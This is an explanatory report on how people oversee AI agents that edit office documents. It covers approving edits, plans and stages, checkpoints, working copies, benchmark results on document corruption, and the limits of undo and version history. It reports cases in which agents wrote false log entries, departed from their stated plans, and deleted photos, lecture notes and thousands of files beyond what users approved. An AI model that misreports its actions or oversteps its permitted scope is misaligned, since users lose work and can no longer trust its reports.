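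Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) used an agent that operates a computer through its screen, and their checks of its work ranged from cursory to thorough. One participant believed a false entry in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart. Others looked closer only when the summary showed signs of a mistake. On one task, 10 of the 12 attempts that people and the agent completed together ended in a wrong result.

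*HANSEL* (2026), a paper on web agents, reports that there is little research on helping users check an agent's work afterwards. A user who doubts a summary has to go back to what the agent did, and when the agent's sources and its record of steps appear separately, she has to piece them together herself. This extra work probably puts off people who would otherwise have checked.

No published field data seem to show how often people read a change report or open version history after an agent has edited a file. Apache's records can't show this either, because they list only who replied. As a rough calculation, if readers notice a mistake 67% of the time, as in the Google Sheets task, about half of all users would have to check in order to match the 35% of flawed suggestions that Tao's students caught by choosing. If only one user in five checks, about 13% of mistakes would be caught, close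 to the share Anthropic's testers caught when shown an approval prompt.

People may check more often than that, because one report for a whole task is less repetitive than 50 prompts, and the manager has to open the proposal anyway to send it to the client. But she may open it only to attach it, and if the agent usually gets things right, she will have the same excuse for skipping the report as for approving the prompts without reading them.

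An unread approval can mislead colleagues in a way that an unread report does not. If the manager clicks "accept all" without reading, her colleagues may assume that she checked the discount and not check it themselves, whereas nobody can claim that she checked it if she ignored the report. The contract would contain the same mistake in both cases, but fewer people would be likely to find it after the unread approval.

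Office software companies could fill much of this gap from their own records by counting how often users open a report, follow a link to a changed cell or reverse an edit within a day. These counts would measure only whether people looked. To learn how many mistakes users miss, a company would have to plant a few harmless errors in test files, as Anthropic did with its commands.

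## Long tasks across many files

The price change has so far taken five edits, which the manager could check in a couple of minutes. Agents now take on much longer jobs. Anthropic's *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* describes a user adjusting an assumption in a workbook while the number in a Word memo and the chart in a slide deck change to match. As jobs get longer, neither approving every edit separately nor leaving the agent alone until it reports works well.

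### Twelve linked edits

Suppose the manager now also has a contract and an invoice template, and the proposal also gives the quarterly instalment and the discounted price for early payers. Changing the rise from 3% to 4% takes 12 edits in five files, and this time the agent gets all of them right.

| File | Edits |
|---|---|
| Workbook | Price-rise cell (3% to 4%); a typed note beside it that gives the rate |
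| Proposal | Price rise; annual fee (£51,500 to £52,000); quarterly instalment (£12,875 to £13,000); price for early payers (£49,955 to £50,440) |
| Contract | Annual fee; quarterly instalment |
| Email | Price rise; annual fee |
| Invoice template | Quarterly instalment; the line that explains the increase |

Every figure is calculated from the same rate, so the files agree only if she accepts all 12 edits or none. Of the 2¹² = 4,096 possible outcomes, 4,094 mix old and new terms. For example, if she rejects only the change to the instalment in the contract, the contract will charge £52,000 a year in four instalments that add up to £51,500.

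She could easily end up there by accident. She might overlook an edit in a file she rarely opens or doubt a figure she has no time to check, or a colleague's change might make one of the edits stale. Suppose she accepts each edit with a probability of 0.9, and suppose her decisions are independent, meaning that accepting one edit makes her no more or less likely to accept the next. Then:

P(all 12 accepted) = 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28

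All 12 edits go through only 28% of the time. In nearly all other cases she accepts some and rejects the rest, because the chance of her rejecting all 12 is one in a trillion. If she accepted each edit with a probability of 0.99, all 12 would go through 89% of the time, but in a job with 100 linked edits, all 100 would go through only 37% of the time.

The 28% figure assumes that the manager's decisions on the 12 edits are independent, but people's decisions probably aren't. Given the rates at which Tao's students accepted sound and flawed suggestions, about 8% of them (0.81⁴ × 0.65⁴) would have accepted all eight if they had decided independently. Nearly a third did. If the manager always accepted or rejected the 12 edits together, the whole set would go through 90% of the time, so the real figure for someone like her probably lies between 28% and 90%.

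The clustering isn't very reassuring, though, because users who accept every edit at once keep their files consistent without checking anything. The files are likely to end up contradicting each other when a user judges each edit on its merits.

One job can also mix the two designs. Anthropic's add-ins for Microsoft's office programs edit the open files in sequence. If the manager has turned on tracked changes in Word, the new rate takes effect in the workbook at once while the proposal's new fee stays pending, so the two disagree until she reviews the proposal. The add-ins also cannot open files, so if the invoice template is closed when she gives the instruction, the agent can make only 10 of the 12 edits. The files are then as inconsistent as if she had rejected the other two.

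Review software could prevent much of this if it tracked which edits depend on each other. Researchers at Microsoft have built something close to that for agents. *LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps a document before an agent edits it. The map records which passages refer to another by name, which depend on another for their meaning, which sit inside a larger section, and which cover similar topics. When the agent edits a passage, the system gives it the linked passages to read. Afterwards, the system checks for references that no longer lead anywhere and for terms that the agent changed in one place but not in others.

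With the map, the average consistency score across six models rose from 57% to 76%. The gain may be partly due to a weak comparison, because the ordinary method gave the model the whole document but let it change only the passage named in the instruction. The system also works on only one document at a time. Wang and colleagues used the map to choose what the agent reads, but a review pane could use it to present the 12 edits as one group, or to warn the manager that rejecting the edit to the contract's instalment would leave the fee above it wrong.

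### Work that builds on pending edits

Waiting for approval slows an agent down even if the manager accepts every edit. For example, an agent may have to change the rate in a workbook, the annual fee that depends on the rate, the instalment in the contract that depends on the fee, and the invoice that charges the instalment. If it can propose each edit only after the manager approves the previous one, and she takes two hours to answer each time, a few minutes of work takes a working day. The delay depends on the longest chain of dependent edits, because the agent can propose independent edits together. A forecast, a report on the forecast and a slide deck about the report make a long chain.

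Alternatively, the agent can carry on as if the manager had already approved its pending edits. In Word, it then has to read passages that contain both the old and new figures and know which one counts. In the workbook, the formula still gives £51,500, so the agent has to calculate the new fee elsewhere. If the manager then settles on 3.5%, the fee becomes £51,750. The agent has to redo the other 11 edits, including any she has approved, and she has to review them again.

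Some edits depend on earlier ones more directly. In *WordEval* (2026), Park, Huang and colleagues tested how well agents carry out editing commands in Word, and they sorted combined edits by how the parts affect each other:

| Type | How the edits depend on each other | What goes wrong if the user rejects the earlier edit |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | They don't; the agent can make them in any order | Nothing |
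| Prerequisite chain | The later edit needs something the earlier one created, such as data labels on a new chart | There is no chart to label |
| Scope-changing | The earlier edit alters what the later one applies to, such as "the third row" after a deletion | The third row is now a different row |
| Layout-coupled | The later edit depends on where the earlier one put things on the page | A shape or picture may land in the wrong place |

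The last column follows from their definitions; they did not test rejections. None of their types quite covers the price change. Word could apply any subset of the 12 edits without difficulty, and only someone who knows that the four instalments should add up to the annual fee would notice the contradiction. A program that checks only whether each pending edit still fits the file would miss it.

### DELEGATE-52: twenty edits with nobody checking

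Applying edits immediately avoids waiting for approval and having only some edits accepted, but each new edit starts from any mistakes the earlier ones left behind. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how quickly these mistakes build up. Its test, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of files from 52 professional fields, such as accounting, crystallography, subtitling and music notation.

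Each set contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word), five to ten possible editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't need. Each task is a pair of instructions, the second of which undoes the first. For a non-profit organisation's accounts, for example, the first instruction is to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, and the second is to merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that made no mistakes would end up with the original ledger, so the researchers did not need an expert to write out the right answer.

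They ran ten of these round trips one after another, which makes 20 edits. The model did each edit in a separate session and could not look back at the original. After each round trip, a program compared the current document with the original:

score after k edits = similarity(original, document after k/2 round trips)

The program first breaks the document into parts that suit its field. For a recipe, the ingredients make up 40% of the score, the steps 40% and the tips 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g loses a lot of points, while writing it as 0.2 kg loses none. A model that ignored both instructions would get a perfect score, so the researchers also checked that the models attempted the edits.

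All 19 models damaged the documents, and by the end the average score was about 50 out of 100. These are the three models that the researchers called frontier models, with an older one for comparison:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
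| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The top three lost 25% on average, in uneven steps rather than a steady loss of a little under 3% per round trip. A "large drop" in the last column is a loss of at least 10 points in one round trip, and such drops account for about 80% of all the damage. The models got through some rounds almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points in a single one. In most of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro had no large drop.

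A user who checks only the first few edits and finds them perfect therefore learns little about the rest. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits (91.5 and 91.1) but finished at 48.3 and 64.1. Weaker models mostly deleted material, which a user may notice because the document has shrunk. The frontier models mostly kept the material but introduced errors into it, as the agent did with the discount, and this may be harder to notice.

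Longer documents, unneeded documents and more edits all lowered scores. GPT 5.4 finished at 91.4 with documents of 1,000 tokens and at 59.9 with documents of 10,000 tokens (roughly 15 pages). Leaving out the unneeded documents raised the final scores of four GPT models by about 3 to 8 points. In an extended test of 100 edits, scores kept falling, though more slowly, and GPT 5.4 ended below 60.

Giving the models tools didn't help either. Laban and colleagues let four GPT models read files, write files and run code instead of typing out the whole document. Their final scores were 6 points lower on average, and GPT 5.4's was 3 points lower. The models had to take in two to five times as much text, and they still tended to rewrite files rather than run code. An office add-in that replaces one phrase or one cell at a time may avoid some of this damage, but the experiment did not test one.

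Results also varied widely by subject. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with practically no loss, but the best model reached 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models did worse on tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, than on local changes to the wording. The price change is a set of local changes, so it would probably damage the manager's files less than these tasks damaged the test documents.

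### Replies and newer tests

No one reviews the edits in DELEGATE-52, so the test doesn't compare propose-and-accept with apply-then-report, or measure either one with a person present. It most resembles apply-then-report with a user who never opens the reports, or propose-and-accept with a user who accepts everything unread. How much damage a real reviewer would have prevented or reversed depends on the share of errors they would catch, which may be higher for a failure that lowers the score by 30 points than for one wrong figure.

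The round trips are also artificial, since an office worker who splits a ledger rarely needs the agent to merge it again. The score doesn't show which half of a trip caused the damage, and it doesn't count errors that the return trip undoes.

A month after the paper, the same three researchers responded to the discussion it had caused with *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026). They called the benchmark a stress test and a diagnostic tool, not a measure of whether users got their work done. They wrote that their tools were a simplified version of what companies sell, and that commercial products can limit the damage with checking loops and field-specific software. They put the loss for strong models at 19% to 34%, which matches the five best models in the paper. The point about commercial products is reasonable, but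 the researchers published no measurements of how much those safeguards help, and their employer sells one of the products.

Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The score rose from 14.7 for GPT 4o to 71.5 for GPT 5.4, only 16 months later, so newer ones may well do better. The closest evidence on current models comes from other tests, which measure different things.

In *DocOps*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 210 tasks with office files and used a program to check the results, including for damage to parts the agents should have left alone. The program's verdict matched a human checker's in 122 of 128 sampled cases. GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the tasks that needed a single edit, but 23.7% of those that required using several documents to produce or update one. Those figures average over several sets of tools. Across all tasks, the model passed 67.1% with its best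 set and 13.8% with a restrictive one. A single wrong element fails a whole task, so these rates can't be compared with DELEGATE-52's scores.

Agents did worst on long tasks in Excel. Averaged over all the models, many of them small, they passed 5.8% of the long Excel tasks and 23.3% of the long PDF ones. Jiang and colleagues put this down to how closely the parts of a workbook depend on one another, since one wrong reference can spread errors through every sheet. The most common kind of failure was a file that looked right but wasn't. For example, an agent might replace the formula in a fee cell with the number £52,000. A change report that listed "£51,500 to £52,000" would look correct, and the mistake would show only when someone next changed the rate and the fee didn't update.

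On short jobs, the newest agents have improved a good deal. Park and colleagues tested eight of them on 546 single edits and 96 tasks that combined several edits, and had three people do the same tasks. These are the pass rates for three of the agents:

| | Single edits | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 | 67.6% | 61.5% |
| ZCode with GLM-5.2 | 58.2% | 39.6% |
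| Three people, on average | 85.2% | 69.4% |

The combined tasks averaged 3.3 edits each. If Opus 5 had failed each edit independently 12.5% of the time, it would have passed roughly 64% of the tasks, but it passed 84.4%. Its mistakes may cluster in certain kinds of edit, or the combined tasks may use easier commands. Either way, compounding the error rate for single edits overstates how quickly long tasks go wrong, at least for this agent.

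These tests were easier for agents than office work would be, because the researchers built each document to contain only what the test needed. That left almost nothing nearby for an agent to change by mistake. Of the 59 documents that Opus 5 got wrong, only one had an unrequested change and four had a change in the wrong place. An agent would have more chances to make these mistakes in a proposal with two unrelated 3% figures, where it could change the wrong one.

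### Approving a plan first

Designers have tried several arrangements between approving every edit and approving none. For the 12-edit job, they differ in when the manager decides and in what her colleagues see while the agent works:

| Design | When she decides | What colleagues see meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Once, before any edit | Files that change as the agent works |
| Approval by stage | After each stage | New terms in the approved stages, old terms in the rest |
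| Checkpoints | Whenever she chooses to look | Files that change as the agent works |
| Working copy | Once, at the end | Old terms everywhere until she approves |

Under plan approval, the agent reads the files, writes a plan and stops. The user corrects the plan and accepts it, and the agent then carries it out. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which the user can edit the plan directly or type a request to change it, and work starts only after she presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept". The system's designers expected this to reveal misunderstandings early, let users add what they know about the task, and let them watch less closely once the work began.

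A plan is a good place to catch whole steps that are missing or wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used AI plans for writing tasks with three kinds of planted mistake: a missing step, unnecessary steps, and steps in an illogical order. The mistakes were plausible, so people had to think about the plan to find them. If the agent's plan for the price change left out the invoice template, the manager could notice that much more easily in a list of five files than in 12 edits. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of its plans.

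Approving a plan would not catch the change to the discount, because the agent makes the mistake only while carrying the plan out. The line "leave the 3% early-payment discount alone" would protect the manager, but an agent would include it only if it had already told the two figures apart. She could add it herself if the plan happened to remind her of the discount. The more exactly a plan lists the intended changes, the more it resembles a set of pending edits and the longer it takes to read. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* already found the agent's plans and explanations frustratingly wordy and repetitive.

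The agent may also depart from its plan. In a small preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common error was a mismatch between what the agent said it was doing and what it did. Even without an error, the plan on the screen is a translation of the agent's internal plan. In *Magentic-UI*, the two do not match, though the system has to be able to apply the user's corrections to the internal plan.

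Accepting a plan can also turn off approval for later edits. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), when users accept a plan, they also choose how the coding agent will work from then on, and one option accepts all its edits automatically. Users who choose it have approved only a description of the work, and the agent reports its edits after making them. The handbook recommends treating a plan like a contract by splitting steps that are too broad, defining what "complete" means for the final file, and requiring another approval before anything goes outside the company.

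Designers can let users check both the plan and the work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested an everyday assistant with users involved in planning, execution, both or neither. Those involved in both could edit, add, delete or split the steps of the plan, then correct the results as the agent worked. Long plans also need better editing tools. The prototype in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) lets people comment on a chosen part of a plan or restructure it at a high level instead of rewriting it line by line.

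### Approving one stage at a time

With staged approval, the agent finishes part of the job, shows the result, and continues only when the user approves it. Dividing the job by file separates edits that depend on each other. For example, a manager could approve the contract but forget the invoice template, and the company would bill the old instalment under the new contract.

Dividing the job into stages by dependence works better. The agent changes the workbook first, and the manager sees that the new fee is £52,000. Once she approves, the agent changes the proposal and the contract, which take their figures from the workbook, and then the email and the invoice template. She makes three decisions instead of 12, and she checks the figure that everything else relies on before the agent uses it in the other files. If she approved each stage independently with a probability of 0.9, she would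 approve the whole job 73% of the time. But a stage gives her more to object to than a single edit does, so 0.9 may be too high.

Nobody checks the stages against each other unless the program arranges it. When the manager sees the invoice template, she may have forgotten which instalment she approved in the contract, so the last stage should show the instalment amounts from both documents side by side. She will also find it harder to question a mistake she missed in the workbook, because the later stages are consistent with it and she has already approved it.

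The agent can also decide when to stop. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that prompts an agent to review its work at set points. Before carrying out a plan, the agent looks for consequential choices the user has left open and asks about them before doing any work that depends on the answer. It reviews the result after carrying out a plan, or after 10 tool calls or five minutes of work. Before reporting, it goes back over tool failures and any material changes it made to the plan. These reviews require nothing from the user unless the agent has a question. But an agent that mistook the discount for part of the price rise would not see an open choice there, so it would not ask.

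### Checkpoints

Checkpoints let the agent keep working without waiting for anyone. The program saves the state of all five files before the job starts and again after each stage. The manager can compare any two checkpoints, or go back to one and have the agent continue from there.

Checkpoints help most when something has plainly gone wrong and the manager needs to find out where. In *When Should Users Check?*, people typically compared the agent's final screen with what they had expected. If the result was wrong, they skimmed the whole record of the agent's work, then went through it step by step from the beginning. Some overlooked the original mistake because the agent had carried on and they assumed it would correct itself later. With checkpoints, the manager could open the middle one, see whether the contract was already wrong, and rule out half the job.

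Checkpoints don't detect errors, so they help only if the user suspects a problem. In DELEGATE-52, most of the damage came in a few large drops, which suggests that a program could detect some of it by comparing each checkpoint with the previous one and pausing the agent when a small request has changed a large part of a file. This check would be cruder than the benchmark's score, which relied on knowing that the document should return to its original state. An ordinary job has no such reference point, and the user may have asked for a drastic change.

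A program can also check that the right things are unchanged and that related figures still agree. Jiang and colleagues' checker, for example, confirmed that worksheets outside the task were untouched. For the price change, a program could check that the four instalments add up to the annual fee, that the workbook still calculates the fee with a formula, and that the contract and the invoice give the same figure. These checks would catch the contradictions that partial acceptance causes, but they would miss a wrong discount if the price for early payers matched it. The next section covers the difficulties of restoring all five files to the same point in time.

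### Working on a copy

The hidden-copy preview can also cover all five files. The agent does the whole job without waiting, because each edit builds on finished text in the copies. Colleagues still see the old terms while it works. When the agent has finished, the manager reviews the new versions alongside a list of the differences, corrects the discount in the copy if she notices the mistake, and replaces all five originals with one approval. Programmers' pull requests work in much the same way.

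This design handles linked edits best because the 12 changes take effect together or not at all. If she objects to one, she can still change it in the copy, where a contradiction does no harm yet and a program can flag it before she merges.

The merge has to be a single step for this to work. If the program replaces the files one at a time and a colleague has the contract locked, four files will have the new terms and one the old. The program should first check that it can replace all five, and otherwise replace none. Colleagues may also have edited the originals while the agent was working. If their changes and the agent's are in different passages, the program can usually combine the two versions, but if both changed the same sentence, someone has to decide what it should say. The combined text also needs checking, because a colleague may have added a paragraph mentioning the 3% rise that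 the agent, working from the older copy, never saw.

Approving all the changes at once is also batch acceptance, and a long job might produce hundreds of them. The copy keeps the originals safe until the manager approves the merge. After that, the company depends on how carefully she reviewed the changes.

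## What restoring an earlier version can and cannot undo

Once the wrong discount is in the manager's files, whether she merged it or the agent wrote it there directly, the company can only put the old figure back. Office software offers four main ways of doing this:

| Tool | What it reverses | What else the user loses | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a tracked change | One edit | Nothing | When someone accepts the change |
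| Undo | The latest actions, newest first | Anything she did after the mistake | When something clears the list or she closes the file |
| Restoring a file version | The whole file | Everyone's later edits to that file | When the storage service deletes the old version |
| Restoring a whole drive | Every file in it | All later work in the drive | After 30 days, on OneDrive |

### Rejecting and undoing

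Rejecting a tracked change is a more precise way to undo an AI edit than restoring an earlier version, and it still works if a colleague has since rewritten another page. Once a manager clicks "accept all", though, she has only the options she would have had if the agent had edited the file directly.

According to Microsoft's *Undo, redo, or repeat an action*, Word, Excel and PowerPoint let a user undo the last 100 actions by default, even after saving the file. Running a macro, a small program stored with a workbook, clears Excel's undo list. A user can raise the limit by editing a Windows setting, but a longer list uses more memory.

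How much of an agent's work one undo reverses depends on how developers programmed the agent. Many agents are add-ins, programs that run inside Word or Excel, and an add-in sends its edits to the office program in batches. Excel used to clear the undo list whenever another company's add-in did this, so the user could undo neither the add-in's work nor her own. *Excel announces undo support for 3rd-party web add-ins* (Wu, 2025) reports that each batch now counts as one undo step. Developers can combine several batches into one step, but a step can cover only 20 seconds of edits by default and 120 seconds at most. If an agent edits a workbook steadily for five minutes, the user will need at least three undos to reverse its work, and she may need dozens.

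*Implement some kind of UndoRecord class in office-js for Office Word* is a request by a developer posting as asokolov (2021) for a way to reverse an add-in's work with one click. A Microsoft employee replied in 2024 that Word groups the operations in each batch. Anthropic tells users of its Word add-in that they can always undo its changes with the usual keyboard shortcut. That may well be true of a short edit, but after a long one the user has to keep pressing undo and checking whether they have gone back far enough.

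An agent can also clear the undo list by accident. Microsoft's documentation for Excel add-ins lists the commands that Excel cannot undo, including deleting a worksheet, copying one and saving the workbook. After an add-in uses one of these, the user can't undo anything that came before it. An agent that copies a worksheet as a backup before editing it therefore stops the manager from undoing her own work from that morning. If the agent saves the workbook when it finishes, she can't undo its edits either, although she still could if she had saved the file herself.

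Undo can't reverse changes made by an Office Script, a recorded or written automation for Excel. Microsoft tells users to restore an earlier version of the workbook instead. Each user also has a separate undo list in Excel, so a colleague who spots the agent's mistake in a shared workbook can't remove it with undo.

### How long old versions last

Version history covers a longer period than undo, but in Microsoft's software it works only for files in OneDrive or SharePoint, the company's online storage services, as Microsoft's *View previous versions of a file* explains. A workbook saved only on the manager's laptop has no version history. On OneDrive she can restore one file at a time. The version she picks becomes the current one, and the version it replaces stays in the list, so she can reverse a mistaken restore.

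Microsoft's pages differ on how long old versions last. *Restore a previous version of a file stored in OneDrive* gives 30 days, though that figure may be meant for personal accounts. *Set default organization version limits for new document libraries and OneDrive accounts* gives a default of 500 versions with no time limit. Administrators can also choose an automatic setting, which Microsoft recommends because it saves storage by deleting more versions as they age. Google has separate rules for files in its own formats, covered in *Find what's changed in a file*, and for other files in its storage service, covered in *Check activity & file versions*.

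| Where the file is | Which old versions the service keeps |
|---|---|
| OneDrive or SharePoint, default for organisations | The latest 500, however old |
| OneDrive or SharePoint, automatic setting | Up to 500 from the first 30 days; then one an hour until day 60, one a day until day 180, and one a week after that |
| Google Docs, Sheets and Slides | No stated period, but Google may merge versions |
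| Other files in Google Drive, such as PDFs and images | Google may delete a version after 30 days or 100 newer versions, unless the user marks it "Keep forever" |

If a service keeps 500 versions of a file, and colleagues and agents add 50 a day to a busy price list, the oldest will be gone after ten days. Time limits, by contrast, affect files that nobody edits. Suppose a company keeps old versions for six months, and in January an agent puts a wrong figure in an invoice template that nobody opens again until August. By then the service has deleted the last good version.

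SharePoint permanently deletes versions that exceed the version history limit, without putting them in the recycle bin. According to Microsoft's *Overview of version history limits for document libraries and OneDrive*, files under a retention policy or a legal hold keep their versions regardless of the limit. A version that a user deletes by hand does go to the recycle bin.

These settings can change without the manager noticing. Harvard announced in *Maximizing Microsoft 365 storage* that it would switch from keeping up to 500 versions indefinitely to the automatic setting, because the old versions took up so much space.

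On Google's services, a user can name a version to stop Google merging it with others. A program could name a version before each of the agent's jobs, but Google allows only 40 named versions per document and 15 per spreadsheet. At three jobs a week, a spreadsheet would reach its limit in five weeks. The owner of a file can also permanently delete all its unnamed versions.

Google Sheets can show the history of a single cell, which is more useful than an old version of the whole spreadsheet when one figure is wrong. But the history may leave out changes made by formulas. If the agent changes the rate from 3% to 4%, the rate cell's history should show the new rate, but the fee cell's history may not show the resulting £500 increase.

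### Restoring a whole drive

Microsoft's *Restore your OneDrive* describes a tool for subscribers that returns every file and folder to an earlier point in the last 30 days. The user picks the earliest activity she wants to undo, and OneDrive selects all later activity as well. Files created since then go to the recycle bin. She can also undo the restore itself.

Microsoft gives malware and mass deletion as reasons to restore a whole file library to an earlier date, and the feature suits both well. It is a poor way to correct one wrong discount, because changing a 4 back to a 3 would also erase a week of the manager's work on other clients' files.

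### A wrong discount noticed at once

If the manager notices the wrong discount as soon as the agent has finished, retyping the figure is the quickest repair. Undo removes the mistake and nothing else only if the agent changed the discount last, in its own batch. If the agent changed the price rise, the fee and the discount in one batch, a single undo reverses all three, and she has to make the two correct changes again. If it sent them as three batches with the discount second, she has to undo the third edit first.

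Grouping the edits helps if the manager decides against the price rise and wants one undo to reverse everything the agent did. That undo still would not cover the workbook or the email, because each file has its own undo list.

### The same mistake a week later

By the following week, undo no longer works because the manager has closed the file. A colleague has also added a page about weekend cleaning, another has corrected the client's address, and the bookkeeper has extended the early-payment period from 10 to 14 days.

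If the manager restores the version from before the agent's edits, she reverses the agent's one bad change but now also loses its two correct ones and her colleagues' three. The service still has the version she replaced, so she can copy the lost work back in, but she has to know what to look for. A colleague who doesn't hear about the restore may not find out that the weekend page is gone until the client asks about it.

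It is much easier to open the old version, read the old discount and type it into the current proposal. That is often all she needs to do if one figure is wrong and she knows which one.

But if the agent changed the discount by mistake, it may have changed other things too. To find them, she needs to compare the version saved just before the agent started with the one saved just after it finished, so that she sees only the agent's edits. Those versions may not be available. Suppose the agent worked at 10.20 and a colleague edited the proposal at 10.40. Six weeks later, a service on the automatic setting has kept the versions from 10.00 and 11.00, and comparing them mixes the agent's edits with the colleague's. Checkpoints at the start and end of every job would avoid this, provided the service never deleted them.

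### Reversing one old edit

Selective undo reverses an old edit without changing later work. Rejecting a tracked change does this for pending edits. A program can offer something similar for applied edits by comparing the file as it was before the agent's job, just after it, and now. Programmers use this method to remove an old change from their code while keeping newer ones.

For each passage the agent changed, the program checks whether the current wording is still the agent's. If it is, the program puts the old wording back. If someone has changed the passage since, the program can't tell what the user wants and has to ask. Suppose a colleague has also agreed a rise of 3.5% with the client, and the manager asks the program to reverse the agent's edits:

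| Passage | Before the agent | After the agent | A week later | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 3% | 4% | 4% | Restores 3% |
| Early-payment period | Ten days | Ten days | 14 days | Leaves it alone, because the agent never changed it |
| Price rise | 3% | 4% | 3.5% | Asks a person |

The agent and the bookkeeper both changed the sentence that contains the discount and the payment period. A program that compares whole sentences would treat this as a conflict and leave the manager to resolve it. A program that compares words could restore the discount and keep the 14-day payment period.

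Selective undo can still leave a contradiction. If the bookkeeper used the 4% discount to work out a price of £49,920 for early payers and typed it on the weekend-cleaning page, reversing the agent's edit restores the 3% but leaves the £49,920, which should now be £50,440. The program cannot detect that the bookkeeper calculated the price from the discount. In a workbook, a formula would have updated the price, but a typed figure stays as it is. The longer a mistake remains in a file, the more figures people are likely to base on it.

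### After the email has gone out

Suppose instead that the manager sends the client the proposal and notices the discount the next day. Restoring the file changes only the company's copy. The client still has a document offering 4%, and now the company's file contradicts it. A colleague who checks the file later could easily conclude that the client had misread the offer.

Old versions are still useful here because they show what the company sent. But repairing the mistake takes a new action, such as a second email that apologises and corrects the figure. Even that may not work completely, because the client could already have accepted the offer. The manager might then decide to honour it, which would cost £520 if the client pays early.

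A mistake can spread beyond a file even if nobody sends it. A colleague might copy the £49,920 into a cash forecast, or read something she should not have seen. Undoing the edit doesn't help in the second case. Microsoft says Copilot shows previews in some shared documents to prevent accidental sharing. If Copilot added an employee's salary to the document, the user could delete it a minute later, but a colleague might already have read it.

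### Restoring several files together

The longer version of the price change involves 12 edits in five files. OneDrive's version history handles one file at a time, so the manager has to restore each separately to reverse the whole job. Of the 32 possible combinations of restored and unrestored files, 30 mix the old terms with the new. The covering email is a further complication because it is a draft in her mailbox, not a file in OneDrive. If she restores the other four files and forgets the email, she will offer the client a 4% rise and attach a proposal for 3%.

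She also has to pick the right moment. Say the agent changed the workbook at 10.01, the proposal at 10.03 and the contract at 10.05. If she returns everything to 10.04, the workbook and proposal will have the new fee and the contract the old one. She needs a common restore point, a set of versions in which all five files agree, and the most recent one is from just before the agent's first edit.

A whole-drive restore returns every file in the drive to the same point in time, including files that weren't part of the agent's job. It doesn't restore the mailbox or files in a SharePoint library, which has its own restore tool. A checkpoint of only the files in the job, taken before the agent started, would work better, but it would have to include any draft email the agent works on.

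Colleagues' later edits cause the same problem as before, but in more files. If only the contract has changed since, restoring all five files would erase that work, and restoring the other four would leave them inconsistent with the contract. The manager would need selective undo across all five files, and the program would have to check afterwards that the fee and instalments agree. The set would not include files the agent didn't edit, such as the colleague's cash forecast.

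### Whether restore can replace approval

*GoEX* (2024) proposes a system for running AI agents in which users check an action after it has happened, rather than approving it beforehand, and roll it back if it was wrong. The paper calls this "post-facto" validation. It pairs undo with damage confinement, which limits how much harm an agent can do. An office program could confine damage by letting an agent draft emails but not send them.

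People often approve wrong edits, which strengthens the argument for undo over confirmation. One example is from February 2026. According to Mint's *Claude AI nearly erases 15 years of photos*, the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with files on the user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. It asked permission to delete temporary Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs.

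Davidov recovered the photographs through an iCloud feature that restores deleted files for up to 30 days. Approval had not protected him, because the request he approved did not describe what the agent went on to do. The changed folders had already synced to his other devices, the files weren't in the trash, and he had no separate backup. He was relieved that the agent had admitted the mistake immediately, because otherwise the 30 days might have run out before anyone looked for the photographs.

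In most reported accidents, the user soon knew about the loss. In November 2026, NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* described how William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked an agent to update page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he came back, the agent reported that it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a set of class notes and had not restored them. Baude recovered everything from the versions kept by Dropbox, his online storage service, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* also reported.

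A wrong discount is a much smaller mistake, but it is harder to recover from because no file is missing and the agent has not detected an error to report. Most of the damage that the best models did in DELEGATE-52 was also hard to notice. If users found only about 13% of the mistakes, as in the earlier rough calculation, even a perfect restore tool could reverse only those and any others found by chance.

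Prior approval misses many mistakes too, but it doesn't take away the chance to restore a file later. Suppose a reviewer catches 35% of wrong edits before they take effect, as Tao's students did, and users later find 13% of the rest. Together they catch

0.35 + (0.65 × 0.13) ≈ 0.43

or about 43%. The true figure could be lower, because people may check less carefully after someone has approved an edit. Still, this is a good reason to treat restore as a second line of defence for the edits that matter most. For minor edits, the extra mistakes caught may not be worth the reviewing.

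Restoring files also works only if the old versions survive whatever damaged the current ones. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a software developer who told an agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The folder of copies contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to his live files. When the agent cleaned up, it followed the links and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored history that Git, his version control system, would have used to rebuild them. Git could still list thousands of file names but could not recover their contents.

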